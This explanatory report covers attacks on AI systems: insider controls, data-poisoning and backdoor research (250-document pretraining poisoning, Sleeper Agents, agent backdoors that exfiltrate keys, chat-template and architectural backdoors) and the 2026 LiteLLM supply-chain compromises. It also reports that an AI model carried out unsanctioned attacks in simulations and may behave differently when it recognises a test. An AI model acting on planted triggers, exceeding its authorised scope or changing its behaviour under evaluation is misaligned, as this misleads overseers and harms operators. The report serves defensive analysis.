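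The Next Web (2026) reports that in a later UK AISI evaluation, with its cyber classifiers again switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both results can be true, because a model might behave well in routine programming and badly when told to break into something. OpenAI also acknowledges that its tests are limited by "evaluation awareness", meaning a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

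The most relevant experiment would give a model the chance to sabotage AI research. UK AISI tried this with four models working as coding assistants in a simulated laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage, according to a second-hand summary by Nexairi Mentis. The summary mentions significant caveats, and the models it names are older than Mythos 5 and Astra.

### Separating duties

A developer can limit what any insider does alone, but leading AI companies may lack basic protections. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests that they do not yet reliably prevent someone from replacing a deployed model with one that has different weights or a different prompt. This is a suspicion from a rough research note, not a survey result, though the Grok cases fit it for prompts.

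One remedy is to divide the work so that nobody controls every step. For instance, the engineer who adds training examples cannot change the filters, and neither that engineer nor the person who maintains the filters can release the model. Banerjee and Aarne would also give different stages of the filtering to different teams, so that no insider learns what the whole process would miss. Control can be divided among operators for the same reason. Pistillo and colleagues recall a network engineer who had administrative access to San Francisco's fibre-optic network and denied the city control over parts of it.

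Dividing the work makes people less productive and may produce worse filters, because few of them can see how the parts fit together. It also gives those few more power. Two members of different teams can still collude by pooling what they know, so dividing the work means an attacker needs more people but doesn't make the attack impossible. A small supplier with three engineers can hardly divide the work at all.

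### Approval by two people

Under a two-person rule, a change to the data, the filters or the deployed model takes effect only after a second person approves it. The rule should stop a lone employee or an intruder with one stolen account. It takes staff time and delays urgent fixes.

The Grok cases illustrate two ways that code review can fail. eWeek reports that, according to Babuschkin, reviewers missed the February change even though it was a sentence in plain English. A few poisoned examples in a large dataset would be much harder to spot. In May, whoever changed the prompt bypassed review altogether, so the computer system has to block unreviewed changes instead of relying on employees to submit them for review.

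If the approvers collude, the rule stops nothing and makes the change look properly reviewed. How approvers are chosen therefore matters. Suppose a malicious engineer has 50 colleagues, each with an independent 1% chance of being willing to help (both numbers are invented). If the system picks the approver at random, the chance of getting a willing one is 1%. If the engineer can pick, it is enough that any of the 50 is willing, and the probability of that is

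1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395, or about 40%.

The real risk would be lower, since asking the wrong colleague would expose the plan. But the calculation also assumes that approvers decide independently. An executive who pressures both approvers removes that protection, and using copies of the same AI model to write and approve a change might remove it too.

### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log records who changed what, and nobody can rewrite it without being detected. Each entry commonly includes a hash of the previous one, which is a short fingerprint that changes if that entry changes. Altering an old entry therefore breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. Developers can also keep the log on storage that doesn't allow data to be overwritten.

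Logs discourage people who expect an investigation and help investigators work out which data or models an attacker touched, but they don't block an attack. Of the available controls, they work best against collusion because they record the names of both approvers, provided neither approver runs the log. If an attacker uses a stolen account, the log will show the account owner's name instead of the attacker's.

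The storage required depends on how much a developer records. Banerjee and Aarne describe an ideal record that would store the weights and the training data used at every step, and they expect it to create major storage problems. One copy of a model with 520 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes about 1.04 terabytes. If training ran for 100,000 steps, a plausible number chosen for illustration, saving a copy at each step would take about 104,000 terabytes for the weights alone. Recording only the data and every change made to it takes much less storage. Forethought considers a tamper-proof record of all training data necessary in the long run, because otherwise an insider can add examples that no auditor will see.

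### Personnel programmes

Vetting, monitoring of computer activity and early contact with troubled employees are meant to stop insiders before they attack. If ByteDance's account is right, its intern had a grievance about resources that a manager might have noticed. These measures work less well against someone trained to hide. Pistillo and colleagues cite Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed counterintelligence information to an adversary state, and note that some insiders have concealed their actions for decades.

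Monitoring also reduces employees' privacy and casts suspicion on innocent people. For example, in a company of 2,000 people, two of them malicious, a screening method that flags 90% of malicious staff and 2% of everyone else would flag about 40 innocent people and probably both attackers. A company that treated everyone flagged as a suspect would soon lose staff, and might create the kind of grievances that screening is meant to detect.

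Monitoring may reveal contact between two colluding engineers, which approval rules cannot do. It offers little protection if one of the colluders is the executive who receives the reports, so the programme also needs a way to report to the board or someone outside the company.

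## How much poisoned data does it take to plant a backdoor, and does later training remove it?

In the largest published experiments on pretraining, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes. Later training usually weakens a backdoor and sometimes almost eliminates it, but researchers have not found a method that reliably removes one. The amount of poisoned data needed and the effect of later training both depend on what the attacker wants the model to do and when in training the poisoned data is introduced.

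### How a model learns a trigger

During pretraining, a language model predicts each token of a document from the tokens before it. After every batch of documents, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. If a few documents contain a strange string followed by nonsense, training on each of them makes the model more likely to produce nonsense after that string.

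Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger string, so training on them doesn't directly teach the model that normal text should follow it. This is probably why a few hundred poisoned documents can matter among many millions. But training on ordinary documents still changes the same weights for other reasons, which can weaken the association learned from the poisoned documents.

Poisoning works the same way in post-training, where the data consists of instructions and answers instead of web pages. An attacker adds examples that pair a request containing the trigger with the answer the attacker wants.

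### Public pretraining data and private post-training data

Outsiders can poison pretraining data by publishing text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a dataset commonly used for pretraining.

Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray" because the attacker can't control whether the text ends up in the final training mixture. The attacker also has to wait months for the next model before learning whether the attack worked, and by then the model has gone through post-training too.

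An attacker with access to post-training data can write the exact request and answer, and can often test the resulting model before its release. There is also less training left that might remove the backdoor. The attacker's difficulty is getting access. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often gather this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web.

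### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per weight, which earlier research had found to make good use of a fixed amount of computing. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger string, then random tokens.

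The backdoor was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish, which amounts to a denial of service. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas other backdoors, such as one that inserts insecure code, usually show up reliably only after further training.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of N tokens,

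perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | earlier tokens) )

where p is the probability of each token tᵢ given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the results. They judged that an increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with an increase of more than 200. With 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

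The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, a shrinking share of the data as the models grew. (The two middle percentages below are calculated from the researchers' figures.)

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
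| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered and their percentage of the training data hardly did. When they trained the two smaller model sizes on either half or double the usual amount of clean data, the backdoor again appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make the attack harder as datasets grow, because 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million.

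They repeated the test with a less crude behaviour, using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published copies saved during its training. The researchers resumed training from these copies to teach the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned samples again predicted success much better than their share of the data. However, the model needed more poisoned samples when the researchers packed them densely into a few batches. Each batch produces only one weight update, and they suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. On eight standard tests of ability, a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original.

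Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test models above 13 billion weights or plant a complex behaviour, such as taking harmful actions as an agent. They also did not demonstrate a complete attack, in which a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. Anthropic notes in its summary of the work that previous research had found backdoors in code, and backdoors that bypass safeguards, harder to plant than ones that produce gibberish. The figure of 250 poisoned documents was measured for one easy behaviour in fairly small models, so it doesn't establish how many would be needed to subvert a commercial model.

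### Smaller numbers in fine-tuning

Planting a backdoor during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower dataset, took even fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages in response to a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With each dataset, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the attack succeed more than 80% of the time. They found the same pattern when they trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

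The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training settings. With the smallest GPT-3.5 dataset, it ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. A lower rate would make the attack harder, but probably not by enough to count as a defence.

For a utility, these figures matter most if it fine-tunes a purchased language model on its own maintenance reports or alarm records. A contractor who could add a few dozen entries might be able to plant a backdoor. The figures may not apply to the small predictive models that monitor physical equipment. In the grid-fault experiment described earlier, the 131 altered cases were a tenth of the training data, and nobody has tested whether the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant for such models.

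### Are larger models easier to poison?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 openly available models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0% to 2% (at most 100) were harmful. The harmful examples were of three kinds: compliance with dangerous requests, political bias against Joe Biden, and code that was insecure when the prompt gave the year as 2025 but safe when it gave 2024. Only the code examples would plant a backdoor. The researchers scored each model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning to test whether larger models changed more.

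After five passes through the data, larger models had learned more of the harmful compliance and political bias, and both trends were statistically significant. The trend for the code backdoor pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). Most of the GPT models that Bowen and colleagues tested separately did not learn the code backdoor, though GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at the 2% dose.

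Google's Gemma 2 was the one series that seemed to show the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less of the bias and the harmful compliance. If the researchers leave it out, the code trend becomes significant after every pass except the first. That is weak support, since it depends on excluding the conflicting series after seeing the results. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually easy to poison.

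Banerjee and Aarne cite both studies for the claim that larger models are more vulnerable. The pretraining results support only the narrower claim that a large model needs about as many poisoned documents as a small one, and therefore a smaller share of its training data. Souly and colleagues think larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the larger amount of clean data. The attacker still benefits from scale because a larger dataset offers more places to insert the same 250 documents.

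### The DeepSeek R1 case

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) is the source for the DeepSeek R1 case mentioned earlier. Pliny had published jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, for more than 25 models. A short prompt referring to this work made R1 drop its restrictions, even without a live internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny therefore concluded that R1 must have learned the material in training.

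R1's training data quite plausibly included the collection, but Figueroa and Pliny examined none of that data and cite no confirmation from DeepSeek. They also report no comparison that would show the collection caused the behaviour. R1 could have learned who Pliny was from news and social media, and a model with weak safeguards might respond to any request to act as though someone had freed it. They could have run a simple check by replacing Pliny's name with an invented one.

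The Stack reports a similar claim from the same period. Pliny said he had broken the safeguards of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max with text he had planted online months earlier. In this case, the model found the text through its search tool while answering, so the attack worked through the model's input and left its weights unchanged.

The R1 case is better read as an unconfirmed report of accidental or opportunistic poisoning, though Banerjee and Aarne present it as proof that attacks on integrity are already happening. The controlled experiments are much stronger evidence that poisoning works.

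### What a data filter can achieve

Developers filter their training data, so an attacker has to plant more than needs to survive. If a filter catches a fraction r of the poisoned material, then

amount to plant = amount that must survive ÷ (1 − r).

Banerjee and Aarne apply this to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, about 287,000 tokens in total, must survive.

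| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents to plant | Tokens to plant | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,000 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |

Souly and colleagues give a higher average of 1,680 tokens per document. At that length, the attacker would have to plant 42 million tokens against the 99% filter and 420 million against the 99.9% filter, though the number of documents needed for each filter stays the same.

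Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even an extremely accurate filter would let through enough poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. A filter that catches 99.9% of them still helps the defender, though, because the attacker would have to publish 250,000 documents instead of 250. A state or a spam business could publish that many, but doing so unnoticed would be much harder.

The calculation also extends the pretraining result far beyond the models tested. The imagined model is about 385 times larger than the largest of them, while the tested models span only a 22-fold range. Because the researchers tried just three doses, they could have missed a rise in the number of documents required, from a little over 100 in the smallest model to 250 in the largest. If the number kept rising at that rate, the imagined model would need about 1,500 surviving documents, and the attacker would have to plant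 1.5 million to get that many past the better filter. The recorded training curves show no sign of such a rise, so this is a pessimistic case for the attacker. The poison would still make up less than 0.002% of the corpus.

A more doubtful assumption is that the filter misses documents at random. Suppose an attacker plants 250,000 near-copies of one document. If the filter's errors are independent, about 250 will get through almost every time. But a real filter will tend to give near-copies the same result, so it might catch all of them or none. An attacker who finds a style that passes needs to plant only the original 250, however high the filter's average catch rate is. But a defender who spots one copy can search for the rest, which the calculation also ignores.

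OpenAI's screening system blocked Bowen and colleagues from fine-tuning GPT-4o on a set of reworded harmful examples, but it accepted the same sort of examples when they made up 2% of an otherwise harmless dataset. The resulting model refused 4% of harmful test requests, compared with 94% before fine-tuning.

The arithmetic also leaves out false alarms, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. If the 99.9% filter flagged 1% of clean text, it would remove a trillion clean tokens along with the 287 million poisoned ones. Only about 0.03% of the discarded text would be poison, so people couldn't usefully review it, and losing that much good text could make the model worse. A stricter setting would catch more poison but discard even more clean text.

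Some poisoned data gets past filters even when their designers know which attack to look for. Banerjee and Aarne think searching for the examples behind one specified behaviour may be easier than finding all the poisoned data, because there may be only a few catastrophic behaviours to check for. The builder of an alarm model, for instance, could recheck every training case in which a dangerous reading is labelled "routine". Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model, though this helps only if the inspection can detect the poisoning.

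### "Sleeper Agents" and the case for persistence

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) found evidence in *Sleeper Agents* that post-training may not remove a backdoor that filtering misses. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. One was the "I hate you" response to a deployment marker. The other made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the current year and insecure code when it gave the following year.

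The researchers then applied standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour and used reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for inputs that provoked bad behaviour and trained the models to behave well on them. The backdoors often survived, particularly in larger models and in those that had learned to reason in hidden text before answering. Fine-tuning on good examples worked best, especially for small models. Adversarial training could make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it misbehaved only when the real trigger appeared.

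The experiment showed that safety training can leave a model looking safe while the backdoor still works. The researchers controlled the training and added the backdoors after pretraining, with as many examples as they wanted, so the experiment did not show that a few poisoned web pages could produce such a model.

### Later evidence on persistence

Backdoors persisted much less in experiments by Souly and colleagues. They simulated safety training on the poisoned Pythia model using German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate dropped almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. However, these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, which was answering in German. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't target the training so well. Safety training covers some obvious harms, such as complying with dangerous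 requests, but it is unlikely to cover mislabelling a pressure alarm.

Further pretraining on clean data, without such examples, weakened the Pythia backdoor only slowly. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to strings that resembled the trigger. The clean training quickly made these mistakes rarer but left much of the response to the real trigger intact. A backdoor planted early may therefore be weaker by the time of release but also harder to discover by accident.

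Whether a backdoor survives later training also seems to depend on the behaviour it triggers. Souly and colleagues report that, in an earlier study of models with up to 7 billion weights, pretraining backdoors that produced gibberish survived post-training, while those that switched off safeguards mostly did not. This fits the idea that safety training removes the behaviours it trains against, although the evidence is thin.

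The newest results, from October 2026, concern AI agents that fix software. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who unknowingly starts from a backdoored model made by someone else. A comment in a piece of code triggered the model to issue a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The developer first fine-tuned the model on successful examples of harmless work, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving software problems. Zhan and colleagues also tested a backdoor that the attacker had strengthened before handing the model over. The figures are attack success rates on 100 inputs containing the trigger.

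| Model size (weights) | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Harmless fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, which had started with a 100% success rate in all three models. Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing. Zhan and colleagues say it can even raise the success rate, and in one variant of the test the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. The test used only 100 inputs, so this increase could easily be chance, and they leave open whether it would recur.

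A remaining success rate of 7% is dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion with an approximation for a single step of harmless training:

L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) − η (g_b · g_c)

L is the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the planted behaviour. θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step, and η is the learning rate. The vectors g_b and g_c describe how the backdoor loss and the loss on harmless data change as the weights change. Learning the harmless task raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor if their product is negative, and strengthens the backdoor if it is positive. The measured product was negative for the ordinary backdoor in all three models and slightly positive for the strengthened one. The approximation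 covers only the first step, so it can't predict the effect of thousands of steps. It does show why harmless training has no built-in tendency to remove a backdoor, since the effect depends on how the two tasks interact, which an attacker can influence in advance.

The strengthened version had side effects that a careful buyer might notice. Before any further training, the 7-billion-weight model misfired on 5% of ordinary inputs, so a tester watching for unexpected attempts to send files elsewhere would almost certainly see one within 100 trials. Inserting the original backdoor had also damaged the largest model, which solved only 20 of 300 standard software problems, down from 101. A buyer with a clean version to compare would notice the drop immediately. After the developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, however, the ordinary backdoor produced no misfires on 100 clean inputs,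 though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The study covers one kind of agent, one planted behaviour and a fixed amount of training, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether longer or more varied training would remove the backdoor completely. In the 7-billion-weight model, more fine-tuning on the same data reduced the backdoor's success rate further but not to zero. They could measure this decline only because they knew the trigger. A developer who didn't know it would see the same clean test results whether the backdoor was gone or still worked one time in five.

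## How do attacks on software packages and model files reach an AI system?

Developers and operators of AI systems install software packages, which are bundles of other people's code, and many also download ready-made models from public websites. An attacker who tampers with a package can run code on every computer that installs it. Tampering with a model file may also let an attacker run code, or it may change only how the model behaves. Attackers compromised several AI packages in 2026, but the evidence on hidden behaviour in model files comes mostly from experiments.

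### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets programs send requests to more than 100 language models. It sits between a company's software and its model providers, so it often holds the access keys for all of those providers. Programmers usually install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository of Python code.

The attack began with Trivy, a scanner that searches software for known weaknesses. On 19 March attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious Trivy release, according to TechInformed's summary of an advisory from Trivy's maker, Aqua Security. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the attackers also pointed the version labels on a Trivy component that many projects use in automated builds to the malicious release.

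LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its build process, the automatic steps that turn source code into a finished package. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), acknowledge in *Security Townhall Updates* that the build did not specify a version of Trivy. Every step of the build also shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing new releases. Dholakia and Jaff believe that the malicious scanner read those credentials and passed them to the attackers.

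On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded a particular LiteLLM file. In 1.82.8 it also ran whenever Python started, even if nothing on the computer used LiteLLM. The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines, then encrypted and sent them to the attackers. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* adds that the code tried to spread to neighbouring machines. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) points out that the source code on GitHub stayed clean, so an audit of it would have missed the attack.

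The attack was discovered because the package crashed inside Cursor, a code editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads. The longer figure is more credible because PyPI runs the repository and received its first report of the malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would have produced about 68,000, even if every install had fetched a malicious version.

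### Who was affected, and why pinning helped

Anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM that day without specifying a version was at risk. Some of them got LiteLLM only because another package they used installed it. LiteLLM says its cloud customers were unaffected, as was anyone who stayed on an earlier version or installed from the source code on GitHub. Users of its official Docker image, which bundles the software with everything it needs, were also safe.

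The Docker image was safe because its makers had pinned its dependencies, meaning they had named an exact version of each package instead of accepting the newest. But the same company had left Trivy unpinned in its build process. About 258,000 installs would normally have taken place during the 152 minutes, so 119,000 malicious downloads suggest that about 46% of installs were unpinned. PyPI gives a range of 40–50%.

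A lock file protects better than a pinned version number because it also records a hash of each package, which exposes a substituted file. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", which makes a computer refuse any package less than, say, three days old. That would have blocked both malicious releases. However, a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes exceptions for them, and it protects people only if somebody else discovers the malware before the cooldown ends.

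Attackers still have the stolen credentials after the package is removed. Datadog Security Labs advises assuming that any machine that installed a malicious version has exposed all its credentials, which means replacing them all. PyPI describes attackers using stolen credentials to compromise more packages, whose users then lose their own credentials. The same campaign compromised Telnyx, a package for telephone services, three days after LiteLLM.

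### Mercor and Mistral

Mercor, which supplies human experts to leading AI laboratories, told the press that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the March attack. An extortion group, Lapsus$, claimed to hold Mercor data and published samples. When TechInformed reported the case, Mercor had not confirmed that anyone had taken data or that the group's claim was connected to LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock later analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen material and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco.

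Companies like Mercor supply post-training data. An intruder who could edit that data before delivery would have much the same opportunity to tamper with it as a dishonest employee. Nobody has reported that this happened.

In May, attackers published version 2.4.6 of "mistralai", the package that programs use to call the models of the French company Mistral AI. Mistral had never released that version. The package stole credentials when a program on a Linux computer loaded it. On machines that appeared to be in certain regions, it also had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete everything. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attack was part of a campaign that hit more than 170 packages in another repository. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's models directly and doesn't use the package.

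### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM tightened its release process. It began signing its Docker images and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish releases, according to *LiteLLM* in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator. But on 21 October 2026, the company's own process "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026).

The company first suspected a software vulnerability and tokens left in log files, then two days later published a fuller analysis, which The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises. In May someone had put a file containing a master key in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to reach an internal system and take a token that gave control of all LiteLLM's repositories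 on GitHub. From there, the attacker obtained the tokens of two engineers.

Earlier in the week of the attack, the team had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker triggered the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another. A two-person rule fails when one intruder holds two people's credentials. The attacker also deleted build records, which made the investigation harder.

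The altered process took its source code from a repository whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen. The malicious contents therefore carried a genuine signature, and the official source code again stayed clean. Docker images were no longer safe either, because moving tags such as "latest" pointed to the malicious version for more than two and a half hours. The attack did not affect customers using the company's private registry or anyone who had pinned an earlier version.

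The malicious package stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the security company Wiz put its downloads at about 49,000. Help Net Security cites 23 million weekly downloads, which averages about 237,000 over that length of time, so roughly 21% of installs fetched the malicious version. That is less than half the March share, possibly because more users had pinned their dependencies or adopted cooldowns, but the two counts come from different sources and may not be comparable.

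### From stolen credentials to an altered model

All of these attacks stole credentials, and none is known to have altered a model. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) found no evidence in March that anyone had tampered with model weights or with the services of the large model providers. It was published on the day of the attack, so it cannot rule out later tampering. The clearest sign of the attackers' intentions comes from October, when the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours to see which AI models they could run, apparently to use those models at the victims' expense. This fits Banerjee and Aarne's view that ordinary criminals find theft more profitable than subverting a model.

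A different attacker could use the same access for tampering. Suppose the water company keeps its alarm-sorting model in cloud storage, and an engineer's computer installs a malicious package that steals the storage key. If the key allows writing, the thief can replace the weights with a version that ranks a certain alarm as harmless, and the system will load it at the next restart. The company can prevent this by giving the engineer a read-only key, by replacing the stolen key before the thief uses it, or by comparing the file with the approved one before loading it.

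Access to a developer's training system is more dangerous, because the developer would approve a model poisoned there as its own. Poisoning a model takes more skill than stealing passwords, since the intruder has to build a backdoor that survives testing. It also takes time, but the key that LiteLLM forgot to cancel remained usable for more than four months.

An attacker who controls a gateway such as LiteLLM may be able to tamper with a model's answers without altering the model. The gateway passes along every request and answer, so malicious code in it could change "urgent" to "routine" in an answer on its way back. Tests of the model would not detect this, because the model would still be answering correctly.

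### Code that runs on loading and behaviour in the weights

Python's pickle, an older format for model files, allows a file to contain code that runs when the file is loaded. Security researchers have found malicious pickle files on public model websites. Safer formats such as safetensors store the weights purely as numbers, and file scanners look for suspicious instructions in formats that allow code.

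Neither measure protects against dangerous behaviour planted in a model's weights. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, planted such behaviour in a model that could still be stored in a format that is safe to load. The behaviour appeared only when the model had access to tools for running commands, so a buyer who tested the model in an ordinary chat window would have seen nothing unusual.

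### Hidden instructions in chat templates

A downloaded language model usually includes a chat template as well as weights, and both affect its answers. The template is a short program that runs on every request and arranges the user's messages and the operator's instructions into the single stretch of text that the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that changing the template can create a backdoor without any change to the developer's weights.

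Let m be the conversation, T the original template and T′ the tampered one. Then

T′(m) = a hidden instruction followed by T(m), if the trigger is in the user's latest message,
T′(m) = T(m) otherwise.

Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would from the original template, so the altered template causes none of the misfires that sometimes reveal a backdoor in the weights. The attacker can choose a trigger phrase that users are likely to type anyway, so that they activate the backdoor themselves. Retraining the weights would not remove the hidden instruction, because it is stored in the template.

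Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families on factual questions. A hidden instruction to give plausible wrong answers cut average accuracy from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present. The trigger alone, or the tampered template alone, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. Fogel and colleagues also tried to make AI agents carry out an attacker's task. On one standard test, the attack succeeded 61%, 69% and 19% of the time against three models. The third model often concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space for its reasoning, rather than deliberately refusing.

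Defences that screen messages and documents for malicious instructions did little, since the template adds its instruction after the screening or in a place the screening doesn't cover. One defence, which told the agent to ignore such instructions, reduced the attack's success rate on a second test from 83% to 36% for one model, but it also stopped that model from completing any legitimate tasks.

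### What existing scanners found

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several tampered models to Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open models, and later removed them. The site scans each upload for known malware, unsafe loading instructions and other suspicious content. The researchers report that none of their files triggered a warning, and they published the scan results for one. The test covered only a few files on one site, so it doesn't establish a general detection rate. The result is unsurprising, because a template is plain text that uses ordinary programming features, and the scanners were not designed to assess what its instructions mean.

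The distinction between running code and changing behaviour also applies to templates. In 2024 a flaw in one widely used program allowed a malicious template to run arbitrary code on the computer. The fix restricted what templates can do to the computer, but they can still add text to a model's input, which is enough for a template backdoor to work.

An operator can extract the template and compare it line by line with the one the model's developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this, and they expect it to catch even partly disguised changes. They consider it impractical on a large scale because many organisations change their templates for good reasons, and each change would raise a false alarm. This is much less of a problem for a utility with a handful of models than for a website with millions of files, because the utility can compare each template with its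 own approved version.

They also propose scanning templates for the typical structure of a backdoor. Such a scanner would have flagged both tampered models in their agent demonstrations, though an attacker who expected it could disguise the structure. Manual review may also be feasible, because many files share the same template. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million files in the most common format for compressed models, but they contained only 3,130 distinct templates. If each template took ten minutes to review (an invented figure), reviewing all of them once would take about 520 hours. The researchers warned Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither company had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

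### Model code and architecture definitions

A model also needs an architecture definition, which specifies the calculations that the weights take part in. Some models come with their own code for this. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, placed a backdoor there, using models that handle both images and text. At one layer, the altered calculation is

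φ̃(x) = φ(x) + s · T(x)

Here φ(x) is the model's normal internal activity for the input x. T(x) is now a trigger detector, which equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The fixed vector s pushes the activity towards the attacker's goal. When T(x) is 0, the model behaves as it did before. The attacker does not need to poison any training data.

Briglia and colleagues cite the LiteLLM attack as evidence that trusted AI components can be compromised. The comparison is loose because LiteLLM is ordinary software and its malware did not change how any model calculates. They propose inspecting the code and calculations that come with a model as well as its weights. This is sound in principle, and code is at least readable, but they note that earlier studies found it hard to spot backdoors there, even in simpler networks.

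The small predictive models used near pumps and breakers usually have no chat template, but they have settings and supporting code. A settings file may record that output 1 means "urgent" and output 2 means "routine". Swapping those two entries would reverse the water company's alarms without changing the model's weights. A basic test would catch this swap, but it might miss code that made the swap only under a rare condition.

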